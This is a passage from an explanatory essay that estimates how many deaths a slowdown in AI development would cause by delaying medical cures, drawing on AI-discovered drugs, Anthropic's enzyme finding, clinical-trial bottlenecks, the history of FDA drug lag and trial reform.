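Even if the FDA approves it, zasocitinib will barely change the number of deaths at stake, because psoriasis rarely kills. The drug could relieve a lot of discomfort, and a count of quality-adjusted life-years, which weight each year of life by the person's health, would include that benefit. When Scientific Computing World reviewed the field, no AI-discovered drug had completed clinical trials and reached patients. Critics are right that these drugs have saved almost no lives so far.

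### Anthropic's enzyme system

Companies have also begun to announce discoveries in basic biology, which Amodei expects to produce most of the acceleration. In September 2026 his company, Anthropic, published the first result from the laboratory it had set up that spring. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says Anthropic's AI model, Claude, made the discovery with only high-level direction from the company's scientists.

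About 950 copies of Claude searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. They found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and chose 20 for a closer look. One copy noticed a string of short, repeated pieces of DNA in viruses that infect bacteria. The string was beside the genes for a known enzyme and a mystery protein, an arrangement that resembles CRISPR. Human scientists then did the laboratory experiments.

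Nobody yet knows what the system does. Early experiments suggest that scientists might be able to program it, as they do CRISPR, but no outside scientists have reviewed the paper. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" in remarks that Anthropic released. Amodei told the UN Security Council that the finding was preliminary but might have uses in gene therapy.

Earlier studies had already identified the enzyme, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. Anthropic claims that Claude appears to be the first to recognise the wider system, including the repeats and the extra protein. A team at Stanford had independently described a comparable but distinct system.

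Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputes that Claude was first. He said his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the announced finding matched their work, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). He also said they had studied the enzyme system for four years and used Anthropic's models for three, according to Cumhuriyet's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek! Enzimi yıllardır çalışan biyolog açıkladı*. They had not published their findings. He wants to know whether Claude reasoned its way to the result or partly drew on his team's work, and he worries that the company used their information to train later versions.

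Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing the system, that it did not train Claude on users' input, and that its biologists cannot see such records. The public evidence does not settle who is right, but the answer matters less than it might seem for judging the harm a slowdown would do. If Mestre's account of his four years is accurate, another group already had much of the finding and would probably have published it before long, so Claude brought forward the announcement of a discovery that would probably have happened anyway. But Mestre's group also used Claude, so their work doesn't show how quickly people would have made the discovery without AI.

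The episode somewhat supports the argument for a compressed century. In less than a day, Claude did a search that the company says would have taken an expert weeks or months, and it was looking for the kind of oddity that once led to CRISPR. But if the new system takes as long to become a tool as CRISPR did, it won't help patients before about 2050.

### What scientists would have found anyway

Rentosertib shows how hard it is to tell which lives other research would have saved anyway. Its lead investigator says that nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before, so researchers without AI might have taken many years to try it. But researchers had long studied TNIK as a target for cancer drugs, and they are also testing other treatments for IPF. Nerandomilast has already slowed the loss of lung capacity in a phase 3 trial. HCPLive (2025) reported that taladegib improved lung capacity in a phase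 2a trial, and did not present it as a product of AI. If one of these drugs is as good as rentosertib, delaying rentosertib would lead to few extra deaths. The number would be higher if rentosertib is much better or helps people whom the others do not.

The same reasoning applies to medicine as a whole, and here a little algebra helps. Suppose the next generation of AI makes research *k* times as fast. An advance that would otherwise take *y* years then takes *y* ÷ *k* years. If a slowdown makes that AI arrive *D* years late, scientists carry on at the old pace for *D* years and do the rest at the new pace. The advance now takes

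*D* + (*y* − *D*) ÷ *k*

years, which is *D* × (1 − 1/*k*) years longer than it would have taken without the slowdown. This holds for any advance that would have taken ordinary research longer than *D* years.

If AI makes research ten times as fast, a one-year slowdown delays each later advance by about eleven months. If AI makes it twice as fast, the delay is six months, and if AI makes it only 10 percent faster, about one month. The objection that scientists would have found the cures anyway is therefore very strong if AI helps only a little, but it weakens as the speedup grows, and a supporter who believes in the compressed century can nearly ignore it.

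The old pace in this calculation already includes help from current models, so *k* measures only how much faster the next models would make research.

### Present systems and superintelligence

The lack of approved AI drugs is weak evidence that AI will never do much for medicine, though critics sometimes cite it. Trials take so long that the drugs that finish them were always designed with old technology. The phase 2a trial of rentosertib began enrolling patients in June 2023, so Insilico designed the drug with systems that are now more than three years old. General-purpose models have improved greatly since then, and no drug designed with the best models of 2026 could have gone through a full set of trials.

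Supporters make the opposite mistake when they cite these drugs as a preview of what superintelligence would do. Insilico developed rentosertib with tools it built for drug discovery. Rentosertib and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, show that specialised scientific AI can be useful. They provide little evidence about whether a general system could do ten biologists' work in the time of one, and even less about ageing. No trial or laboratory result has tested those claims so far.

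The argument against a slowdown usually depends on AI more powerful than any company has built. A prediction that AI will defeat most diseases within a decade, for example, assumes a system like Amodei's "powerful AI" or Bostrom's superintelligence. The prediction may still be right. But Barnett's demand for consistency applies to his own side too, so anyone who counts the cures from a superintelligence must also count the risks of a superintelligence rather than the risks of a chatbot.

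Some evidence could narrow the disagreement before anyone builds such a system. If newer AI-discovered drugs succeeded in phase 2 at a rate well above 40 percent, that would suggest AI had become better at understanding disease. It would also help the case for a compressed century if biologists widely adopted a laboratory method that AI had invented. If neither happened while models improved rapidly for several years, the case for a large share would look much weaker.

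### Low, middle and high values

The formula for lives lost uses the preventable share, which is the fraction of yearly deaths that the next generation of AI would prevent beyond those that research would have prevented without it. One way to estimate it is to multiply the share of deaths that the accelerated research would eventually prevent by (1 − 1/*k*). Nobody has measured either input, so the values below are judgements, and readers with good reasons for other values can use those instead.

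| Value | How fast research becomes | Deaths the research would eventually prevent | Preventable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.1 times as fast | 10% | about 1% |
| Middle | 2 times as fast | 20% | 10% |
| High | 10 times as fast | 55% | about 50% |

The low value assumes that AI keeps doing what it has done in trials so far. Under that assumption, it helps chemists design good molecules quickly, but biologists still struggle to work out what those molecules should act on, and new drugs still add months of life more often than they cure. A value of zero, which assumes the next models will add nothing, seems too pessimistic given the time Insilico saved and the high success rates in phase 1.

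For the middle value, suppose that Amodei is right about discoveries but wrong about everything that follows them. AI would then make research almost twice as fast, as in the example of the ten-year advance. Cancer now causes about 15 percent of deaths worldwide. To prevent a fifth of all deaths, research would have to prevent most cancer deaths and make some progress against other diseases, or prevent fewer cancer deaths and make more progress against other diseases.

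The high value applies if the compressed century happens as Amodei forecasts. Deaths from cancer and infections nearly disappear, heart disease and dementia kill far fewer people, and the new treatments reach most of the world. The remaining 45 percent of deaths come from accidents and violence, the frailty of old age, and diseases that resist treatment or that patients cannot get treated. Amodei's forecast already assumes quick trials, so a reader who accepts all of it should combine the high value with a pass-through close to 1. A reader who accepts his claims about laboratories but not about trials should use a lower pass-through.

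None of the values includes a cure for ageing, which has to be counted separately. Barnett's figure of nearly a billion deaths from a ten-year delay depends on such a cure. About 900 million deaths are projected for 2044 to 2053. Even if treatments reached patients a full ten years later, the delay would account for about 450 million of those deaths under the high value, 90 million under the middle value and 9 million under the low value.

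## Working out how much of an AI delay reaches patients

Turning a preventable share into a number of lives still requires the pass-through, the share of an AI delay that becomes a delay for patients. Critics of the argument often treat it as close to zero. They say experiments, trials and delivery are what hold medicine back, so patients would hardly notice if the AI came a year or two later.

A "bottleneck" here can be either a fixed wait, such as the years it takes to see whether patients survive, or a limit on how many treatments can be in trials at once, which forces others to queue. A delay in AI can be nearly harmless to patients if treatments have to queue, but not if there is only a fixed wait.

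### When the wait is fixed

Suppose a drug will always need eight years of trials. If researchers discover it in 2030, patients get it in 2038. If a slowdown delays the discovery until 2031, patients get it in 2039. The full year of delay reaches patients, so the pass-through is 1. If the drug would prevent 500,000 deaths a year, the one-year slowdown results in 500,000 more deaths. If trials took only two years, patients would get the drug in 2032 or 2033, and the number of additional deaths would be the same.

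A commenter on *The costs of caution* offered the COVID-19 vaccine as an example of a bottleneck. A faster design would have gained little, but if scientists had designed the vaccine a year later, the trials would also have started a year later, and people would have gone through another year of the pandemic without it.

Long trials limit how much AI can add. Suppose an advance needs five more years of laboratory work and then ten years of trials, and new AI makes the laboratory work ten times as fast. Patients get the treatment after 10.5 years instead of 15, which is far less than a tenfold gain. If the AI arrives a year late, researchers do one year's work at the old pace and the other four years' work in about five months, so patients get the treatment after 11.4 years, 0.9 years later than they would have without the slowdown. The length of the trials doesn't affect this delay, because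 the same ten years are in both totals.

The preventable shares of 1, 10 and 50 percent already account for the missing tenth of a year, so the pass-through should cover only what happens after the discovery. Otherwise a reader would apply the same discount twice.

Even very short pauses delay drugs on average. If a company decides once a quarter which drugs to put into trials, a three-week delay will usually make no difference, but occasionally a drug will just miss the meeting and lose three months. Averaged over many drugs, the loss is about three weeks.

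Bostrom concedes that systems close to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, are unlikely to bring large, quick falls in mortality, because many new treatments must go through long trials and then need more time to reach enough of the world. He is writing about the period before anyone fully deploys the most capable systems. Critics might quote this concession, but he uses it to argue for keeping that period short, since people would go on dying at about the present rate until it ended.

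In his main calculations, mortality drops as soon as superintelligence is launched. If trials and scaling up took another ten years, delaying the launch by a year would still postpone the full effect by a year. But more of the people alive today would die before the treatments arrived, whether or not AI was delayed. That weakens his case somewhat, because he counts only people who already exist.

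### When trials are full

Now suppose trials have room for 100 new drugs a year, 7 of every 100 eventually reach patients, and several hundred more are waiting to be tested. New AI lets researchers propose 600 drugs a year of the same quality. Trials still test 100 and yield 7. If a slowdown delays the AI by a year, the queue is shorter, but patients still get 7 drugs, so the pass-through is 0.

This holds only while the queue lasts. If companies and hospitals later expand trials enough to clear it, the missing year of candidates begins to matter. And if developers can tell which of the 600 are most promising, they can choose a better 100 to test from a longer list.

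The result also changes if AI improves the candidates. If 14 in 100 succeed instead of 7, the same 100 places yield 7 more drugs a year. A one-year slowdown makes patients wait another year for those extra drugs, even if the queue stays full.

In every row of the table below, AI would raise yearly output from 7 drugs to 42 if trials could test every candidate. The rows differ in how much of the gain comes from more candidates and how much from better ones.

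| Candidates a year with AI | Share that succeed | Drugs a year with 100 trial places | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 7% | 7 | 0 |
| 300 | 14% | 14 | 0.2 |
| 150 | 28% | 28 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 42% | 42 | 1 |

The pass-through here is the share of the 35 extra drugs that trials could still deliver with 100 places. Strictly speaking, a full queue reduces the benefit of AI rather than the length of the delay. The number of lives lost is the same either way, unless the reader has already reduced the benefit to account for the lack of trial places.

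### How long trials take and how often drugs fail

Real trials involve both fixed waits and queues. The lengths in the next table come from *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018), which is based on records from 2000 to 2015. The success rates come from *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024), which covers 10,954 development programmes between 2014 and 2023, each for one drug in one disease.

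| Stage | Median length of a trial | Share of programmes that move on |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 1.6 years | 47.3% |
| Phase 2 | 2.9 years | 28.0% |
| Phase 3 | 3.8 years | 55.0% |
| Regulator's decision | not given | 91.8% |

Multiplying the success rates together shows that 6.7 percent of the programmes that enter phase 1 end in approval. Wong and colleagues got 13.8 percent by tracing each programme from its first trial to its last, and by assuming that a drug in phase 3 had passed phase 2 even when the phase 2 record was missing. Cancer drugs spend a median of 13.1 years in trials, about twice as long as drugs for other diseases.

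Clinical development as a whole took a median of ten years in 2025, according to IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First-in-Human to Approval* (2026). IQVIA, which runs trials for drug companies, attributes this to the time it takes to enrol patients, the length of the trials and the gaps between them. IQVIA's *Global Trends in R&D 2025* (2025) reports that the gaps added about 17 months in 2024, down from 32 months in 2022. They grew by three months in 2025, according to the IQVIA Institute, the company's research arm.

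The time a company spends deciding about phase 3 doesn't depend on how fast tumours grow or patients recover, so a good part of the ten years could be cut without any change in biology. For the pass-through, though, this idle time counts as a fixed wait, because a company that takes 17 months to decide on a drug discovered in 2030 will probably take about as long on one discovered in 2031.

### Evidence of a queue

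A shortage of trial places would show up in enrolment times. In *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), an IQVIA executive writes that the time taken to enrol patients rose from 14.9 months in 2024 to 16.3 months in 2025. He adds that trial staff face more complicated protocols and more administration, often without extra capacity.

Enrolling too few patients is also the most common reason that trials stop early. In *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage*, Razuvayevskaya, Lopez and colleagues (2024) used a language model to classify the reasons researchers gave for stopping 28,561 trials. About 37 percent stopped because they had enrolled too few patients, only 7.6 percent because the treatment did not seem to work, and 3.4 percent because of safety or side effects.

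*Exploring scalable assessment methods for terminated trials in ClinicalTrials.gov* covers 367 trials that university medical centres in Germany and California ended early. Slow enrolment stopped 48 percent of them and lack of funding 4 percent. The funding figure probably understates how often money limits trials, because a trial that never found a sponsor would not be in the sample.

These figures are far from proving that trials are full. Only 7.9 percent of trials stop early, according to Razuvayevskaya and colleagues. They also found that trials reportedly stopped because of poor enrolment had weaker genetic evidence behind them, which you would not expect if bad luck with recruitment were the only cause. They suspect that some of the people running these trials had lost confidence in the treatment.

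Trial capacity can also grow. The number of registered trials doubled between 2004 and 2025, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Two Decades of Rising Protocol Complexity* (2026), with faster growth outside industry than within it. But each trial has also become more work. The median number of endpoints, the outcomes a trial sets out to measure, rose from three to seven over the same period.

The queue is probably worst in cancer. Chancellor describes a field crowded with drugs that closely follow one another, where only the most distinctive have much commercial future. An AI that proposed fifty more drugs for a target that ten companies already pursue would mostly add to the competition for the same patients. A disease with few candidates has no such queue, so a year's delay in finding its first good drug would make patients wait about a year longer.

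Chancellor's figures show that drug pipelines have kept growing while the estimated chance that a drug entering phase 1 wins approval has fallen, from 10.4 percent in a 2014 analysis to 6.7 percent. He thinks companies needed the larger pipelines to make up for the failures. Part of the decline comes from companies now looking for signs of benefit as early as phase 1 and giving up on weak drugs sooner. Even so, twice as many candidates would not necessarily produce twice as many treatments.

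### Why better candidates matter more

Most drug failures have causes that more trial capacity would not fix. *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of drug failure going back to 1963. It attributes 77 percent of failures to biology, meaning that the drug did not work well enough, harmed patients or did not behave as needed in the body. The paper uses this result to argue for alternatives to animal experiments, and some of its authors belong to organisations that oppose such experiments. But Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, who are not campaigning against animal experiments, cite a similar figure, with 79 percent of failures due to poor efficacy or safety.

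This is compatible with the finding about enrolment, because a trial that stops when too few patients sign up is different from one that finishes and shows the drug doesn't work.

If AI could pick better drugs, it could therefore get far more out of existing trials. But if more drugs passed phase 2, more would have to go through phase 3, which needs the most patients. With Chancellor's rates, 100 drugs in phase 1 become 47 in phase 2, 13 in phase 3 and about 7 on the market. If AI doubled the success rate in phase 2 to 56 percent, about 13 would reach the market, but 26 would first have to go through phase 3. Better results in phase 3 itself would need no extra trial places, but 55 percent of drugs already succeed there, so even a perfect record would not quite double the number reaching the market.

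Genetics offers some evidence that researchers can choose drug targets better than they usually do. Trials that stopped because of poor results were less likely than other trials to have genetic evidence linking the drug's target to the disease, and two-thirds of the drugs that the FDA approved in 2021 had such evidence. AI has yet to show the same benefit. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports that AI programmes do better than others in phase 1 and about the same in phase 2, as did the earlier analysis of AI-discovered drugs.

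### Whether AI could shorten trials

Supporters of the argument can also reply that advanced AI might shorten the trials. It could find better biomarkers (measurable signs of disease, such as a mutation or the level of a protein in the blood), simulate a drug's effects, or help design trials that need fewer patients and less time.

If this is right, a slowdown would cost more lives than the formula suggests, because it would also delay drugs that AI had no part in discovering. Suppose an ordinary drug starts eight years of trials at the beginning of 2030, just as a new AI lets trials run twice as fast. The drug reaches patients at the beginning of 2034. If the AI comes a year late, the first year of trials runs at the old speed and the remaining seven years of work take three and a half, so the drug reaches patients six months later. Other drugs in trials at the time would also be delayed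 by up to six months.

The best evidence for biomarkers comes from Wong and colleagues, who found that drugs whose trials used them to select patients had a 10.3 percent chance of approval, compared with 5.5 percent for the rest. Nearly all of this evidence comes from cancer. It also doesn't show that the biomarkers caused the difference, because a company is more likely to have a good biomarker when it already understands the disease. When the researchers included trials that were still testing new biomarkers, the advantage disappeared. A higher success rate also doesn't mean trials are shorter. To save years, a biomarker would have to predict survival so reliably that doctors no longer needed to wait to find out how long patients lived.

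Trial design has a stronger record of saving time, though the savings did not come from AI. *Financing drug development via adaptive platform trials* draws on a trial of several treatments for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. The trial combined phases 2 and 3, enrolled about 160 patients for each treatment and followed them for six months. The paper estimates that both phases together take 37 months (about 3 years), compared with a typical 6.7 years when they run one after the other. ALS advances quickly, so six months can be enough to see whether a drug is slowing it. The same design would save much less time in testing a drug meant to prevent dementia twenty years from now. Changes to trial rules could make such designs more common without any new AI.

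Simulation has the least evidence behind it. Filipova and colleagues describe computer models as one possible replacement for animal tests, which come before any trial in patients. To replace phase 3, a simulation would have to predict how a new drug affects thousands of different people. That still looks a long way off, given that nearly three-quarters of drugs fail in phase 2 after researchers thought them good enough to test.

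Companies already use AI to set up trials and find patients, and they are exploring whether it could close the gaps between trials. Even so, the median development time rose from 8.9 years in 2024 to ten in 2025, according to figures in Applied Clinical Trials. Roland sees AI affecting success rates at small companies but not overall speed. This evidence is a poor test of current AI, since many of the programmes that finished in 2025 had started around 2015, but it gives supporters no reason to assume that trials will soon become fast.

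### After approval

Patients can miss out on a drug even after it has passed all its trials. In the United States, nearly two-thirds of prescriptions for newly launched drugs go unfilled in the first year, and coverage stays limited for several years, according to the IQVIA Institute. Some of those patients may take another drug instead, so the figure doesn't mean that two-thirds go untreated.

If insurers take three years to cover any new drug, that adds another fixed wait, so it does not lower the pass-through. *M* already excludes patients who would never get the drug. Governments could save lives now by paying for treatments that already work, which is a good use of money with or without a slowdown, but it would not help people whose disease has no effective treatment.

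### Low, middle and high values

The evidence supports a range for the pass-through, but the values in it are judgements, like those for the preventable share. A low value of 0.2 is reasonable if AI mostly produces more candidate treatments of about the present quality, in fields where trials are already short of patients. Even then the value should be above zero, because some diseases have no queue of treatments waiting for trials, and developers can choose the best candidates from a longer list.

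A middle value of 0.6 seems reasonable, assuming that AI improves the quality of candidates a good deal but enrolment and phase 3 capacity hold back some of the gain. A high value of 1 applies if AI works mainly by finding drugs that are much more likely to succeed, or if trial capacity grows as fast as the supply of good drugs.

It would be odd to combine these pass-through values with just any preventable share. An AI that could eventually prevent half of all deaths would have to find treatments much better than today's, which would go to the front of any queue and, as Amodei argued, need smaller trials. So a high preventable share belongs with a high pass-through. The low preventable share assumed an AI that designs molecules well but cannot tell what they should act on, which would mostly make the queue longer.

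At the 2024 death rate, a one-year slowdown would lead to about 125,000 more deaths if both values are low, 3.7 million if both are in the middle, and 31 million if both are high. These totals assume that a proposal delays the relevant AI by a full year and that nothing else would bring the same cures.

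## Checking whether trial and regulatory reform would bring cures sooner

Many critics of the argument think patients could get some of the same cures without faster AI. Drugs spend about ten years in clinical development, and some of that time is idle, so these critics say anyone who counts deaths from delay should first reform drug trials and approval.

For half a century, economists have estimated deaths from drug delays that they blamed on the US drug regulator. Their estimates had many of the same problems as estimates of deaths from slowing AI.

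### Thalidomide and the 1962 rules

Thalidomide went on sale in Germany in 1957 as an unusually safe sedative. Companies sold it in more than 40 countries before doctors linked it to severe birth defects, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution*. About 10,000 babies were born with damaged limbs and other defects. The United States had few cases because the FDA had not yet approved the drug.

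At the time, the FDA could block a new drug only on safety grounds, and had at most 180 days to do so. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings since 1959 on companies that sold dubious drugs at high prices, but his bill might well have failed without thalidomide. The law Congress passed in 1962 made companies prove that a drug was effective, removed the FDA's deadline and gave the agency control over trials in people.

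In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman found that companies had introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical drugs a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. His statistical model of the earlier years, based mainly on the size of the drug market, predicted about 41 a year for the later period too, so he blamed the whole fall on the new law.

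He then estimated that buyers lost $300–400 million a year in consumer surplus, which is the difference between what they would have been willing to pay for the missing drugs and what they would actually have paid. He compared this loss with the money people no longer wasted on useless drugs, which he put at no more than about $150 million and probably less than half of that. He concluded that the law was like a 5 to 10 percent tax on everything Americans spent on medicines.

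This estimate is in dollars, and the paper leaves out drug safety, which Peltzman covered in a longer study. Three years later, Reason's *Spotlight* (1976) described the same $300–400 million as the cost of "sickness and death that could have been prevented". A reader could easily have thought Peltzman had counted patients.

His data also contain some support for the law. Using the American Medical Association's assessments of new drugs, Peltzman classed 8 of the 80 from 1960–62 as "not effective", compared with 2 of the 94 from 1964–70. He thought the difference could be chance, and that even if it was real, the money saved was small. But a patient who takes a useless drug may also go without a useful one, and a study of spending would not measure that harm.

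The other weak point is the claim that the law caused the whole decline. Gieringer's later review of the evidence, *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* (1985), noted that the slowdown began some months before the law took effect and that other countries saw a similar one. Thalidomide had frightened companies and patients everywhere. Peltzman's best reply was that the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only about half as many in 1966–71. The law probably caused much of the decline, but not all of it.

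### Beta-blockers and the drug lag

By the late 1960s, Europeans were getting some drugs months or years before Americans. Critics called this the drug lag, meaning the delay that testing and approval rules add before patients get a treatment. According to the Cato Institute's *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies*, the US General Accounting Office found that approval took 34 months, although the law allowed six.

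Gieringer estimated the deaths caused by drug delays, using the same rule as the formula for an AI slowdown. He reasoned that if a drug saves 1,000 lives a year, delaying it by a year leads to 1,000 deaths. He estimated how far new drugs had cut American death rates between 1950 and 1977, mostly by preventing strokes and treating high blood pressure, and calculated that a one-year lag in all new drugs would lead to 37,000 to 76,000 American deaths per decade.

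He admitted this might be too high. Doctors had effective drugs for high blood pressure in the 1950s but made little use of them until a public education campaign in the early 1970s. If the drugs had arrived a year later, many patients would still have started taking them on the same day, so the pass-through, in the terms used for AI, was well below 1.

The most famous case concerned beta-blockers, which slow the heart. In November 1981 the FDA approved one of them, timolol, for preventing second heart attacks, and estimated that it could save 6,500 to 10,000 lives a year. The decisive trial had come out seven months earlier, so Gieringer attributed 4,000 to 5,800 deaths to the FDA's review. But the pharmacologist William Wardell pointed out that there had been some evidence since 1974. If the delay is counted from then, it lasted seven years and led to 45,000 to 70,000 deaths.

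The two totals differ by a factor of more than ten because they rest on different assumptions about how much evidence a regulator should wait for. The larger one also assumes the drug was unavailable, although American doctors had been able to prescribe propranolol, another beta-blocker, since 1968. They were reluctant to use it for a purpose the FDA had not approved. Econlib explains that the FDA was cautious because long-term use of beta-blockers might cause tumours.

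Practolol, another beta-blocker, shows why these cases are hard to judge. Wardell estimated that it could save 10,000 American lives a year. The FDA never approved it, and in Britain about 1,000 people later claimed that it had injured them, around 100 of them severely. A critic of the FDA can argue that the lives saved would outweigh those injuries, while a defender can reply that patients needed a beta-blocker but got safer ones by waiting a little longer.

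### What the rules prevented

Gieringer estimated that thalidomide would have harmed 10,000 to 19,000 Americans if the FDA had approved it. He also listed the world's other large drug disasters since 1950. Inhalers with an unusually strong dose of an asthma drug killed about 3,500 people, mostly in Britain, and a diarrhoea medicine killed or disabled thousands in Japan. Together, these figures are smaller than the higher estimates of deaths from the drug lag.

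Critics add that the FDA was lucky. The Cato Institute (2024) argues that the agency learned of thalidomide's dangers when the public did, so its review deserves no credit. Later researchers found no birth defects in 13 of 22 animal experiments with the drug, so more laboratory tests might not have helped. The Cato Institute, which also published Gieringer's article, is libertarian and opposes much of this regulation, but its point is a good one.

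Waiting still helped, because although the FDA had not found the danger, its delay gave European doctors time to find it. Delay protects a country in this way only if another country uses the drug first. As Gieringer observed, if every country had been as cautious as the United States, Americans might have suffered the disaster themselves.

The casualty list also leaves out drugs that companies never tried to sell because they knew the FDA would ask for proof. Nobody can count those drugs, or the good drugs that companies abandoned because the proof would have cost too much, so both sides in the dispute have incomplete counts.

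The American drug lag has since mostly reversed. For cancer drugs approved in 2010–2019, the FDA took a median of 200 days to decide and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) took 426, according to *Cancer Therapy Approval Timings, Review Speed, and Publication of Pivotal Registration Trials*. *FDA and EMA Approvals of New Breast Cancer Drugs* reports that 71 percent of all new drugs the FDA approved in 2014–2018 reached the United States first. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* found an average gap of only about a month across all drugs both agencies approved in 2013–2023.

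In the 1970s, reformers could hope to save two years by speeding up the FDA's paperwork. Faster paperwork would save less time now, because the FDA often decides on a cancer drug in less than seven months. Most of the remaining time goes on the trials themselves.

### Eroom's law

Drug research has also become far less productive. In 2012, Jack Scannell and colleagues showed that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. That is a fall of about a hundredfold over sixty years. They called the trend Eroom's law, spelling "Moore" backwards, after Moore's law, the rule that computer chips keep getting cheaper and faster.

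Over the period, companies kept winning 20 to 30 new drug approvals a year, but they came to spend far more on each. Meanwhile, research tools improved enormously. Sequencing DNA, screening chemicals and modelling molecules all became cheaper, in some cases by orders of magnitude.

Scientists have gained much faster tools before, and the cost of developing a new drug kept rising. This is probably the best historical evidence against a large benefit from AI, but the reason costs rose matters. OECD's *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* attributes much of the rise to past success. A good drug becomes cheap once its patent expires, and any new drug for the same disease has to beat it. Companies therefore move to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, where laboratory models poorly predict what will work in people.

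In the 1950s and 1960s, researchers also experimented on patients in ways that would now horrify people. Stricter rules therefore partly explain why productivity fell, but cutting paperwork could not restore it to its old level.

The quality of the laboratory models may matter most. In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley found that raising the correlation between a test's ranking of drugs and their results in patients by 0.1 could help as much as testing ten or even a hundred times as many drugs. An AI that produced more molecules would resemble the earlier fast tools that failed to stop Eroom's law, unless it could also predict what happens in patients.

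The long decline stopped around 2010, and approvals have since roughly doubled. Part of the improvement comes from drugs for rare diseases, each of which helps fewer patients. *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move*, a report by the consultancy Deloitte, found that the average cost of a new drug at the large companies Deloitte follows rose from $1.19 billion in 2010 to $2.67 billion in 2025. At that pace, costs double about every thirteen years. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024), a review of the 200 largest drug companies, concluded that a lasting turnaround "remains elusive".

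### How fast trials can be

People usually cite the COVID-19 vaccines as proof that trials can go faster. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. In late July, Pfizer and BioNTech began the last stage of their trial, which enrolled more than 43,000 volunteers, and British regulators authorised the vaccine on 2 December. The companies overlapped stages that normally follow one another, regulators reviewed data as they came in, and governments ordered doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked.

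The economist Casey Mulligan calculated in *Peltzman Revisited* (2021) that the quick approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 had very large net benefits, because it improved health and changed the course of the economy. He adds that people who cannot get an approved treatment often turn to untested ones, a harm that most studies of drug regulation leave out.

Some of that speed came from the pandemic. The trial could finish once enough volunteers had caught COVID, and the virus was so widespread that it reached 170 cases in less than four months. Regulators also accepted about two months of safety data for a typical volunteer, and doctors found rare side effects, such as inflammation of the heart, only after millions of people had been vaccinated. Accepting such limited safety data was clearly worth it for a vaccine against a disease that was killing thousands a day, but it might not be for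 a drug that healthy people could take for decades.

Britain's RECOVERY trial is a better model for ordinary medicine. It tested existing drugs on hospital patients with COVID, using a short protocol that busy doctors could follow. It enrolled its first patient on 19 March 2020 and had a result for dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, less than three months later. The trial compared 2,104 patients given the drug with 4,321 given usual care. Among patients on ventilators, 29.3 percent of those given dexamethasone died within 28 days, compared with 41.4 percent of those given usual care. Patients who needed no oxygen did no better on the drug, and perhaps did worse.

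The trial gave up little safety, since doctors already knew dexamethasone well. It mainly gave up detail, collecting only a few important facts about each patient. It was quick because many patients were in hospital at once and the outcome, death within 28 days, could be measured quickly. A cancer trial could copy the simple protocol but would still have to wait for its outcome.

Very little of this lasted. Deloitte found that companies' development times fell during the pandemic, but that the urgency and willingness to cooperate faded as the emergency passed.

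Australia has had a quicker system in normal times for more than thirty years. For most early trials, an ethics committee reviews the plan and the researchers only have to notify the national regulator, which can inspect the trial or stop it. In the United States, the FDA also reviews the plan. Trials begin about twice as fast in Australia, but that figure comes from informal interviews with people in the industry.

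China goes further in some fields. Doctors in Chinese hospitals can run early studies, particularly of cell and gene therapies, if the hospital and its ethics committee agree, without first asking the drug regulator. Companies can use the results to decide whether full development is worthwhile. In September 2025 China also introduced a route that cuts the regulator's review of some company trials from 60 working days to 30. The hospital studies skip the regulator's independent check before the first patient receives an untested treatment. If a patient died, it might set back research well beyond that hospital, as happened in gene therapy.

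### Current proposals and recent changes

Ruxandra Teslo, a geneticist who co-founded the Clinical Trial Abundance project, wants the United States to adopt a system like Australia's. In a report for the Institute for Progress, she also proposed letting researchers choose which ethics board reviews their trial. That could end long waits at slow boards, but boards might then compete by being lenient. *A vision for clinical trial abundance* criticizes earlier reforms for trying to do too many things at once.

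Teslo's most important proposal concerns surrogate endpoints, which are measurements that predict whether a patient will benefit. A trial of a drug for osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, normally has to show that the drug prevents fractures. *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (Teslo, 2026) reports that because fractures are fairly rare, companies enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and spend $500 million to $1 billion. If bone density predicts fractures well enough, a trial can measure bone density instead, in fewer people over about two years.

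Researchers spent 12 years getting the FDA to accept bone density for this purpose, which it did in December 2025. They spent much of that time collecting data from companies that had no reason to share it. The delay probably also reduced investment in research. Teslo cites a 2015 study which estimated that getting a cancer treatment to market one year sooner raises research investment by 7 to 23 percent.

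A surrogate can also mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because these predicted death. When researchers ran a trial that counted deaths, patients on two of the drugs died more than twice as often as those on placebo.

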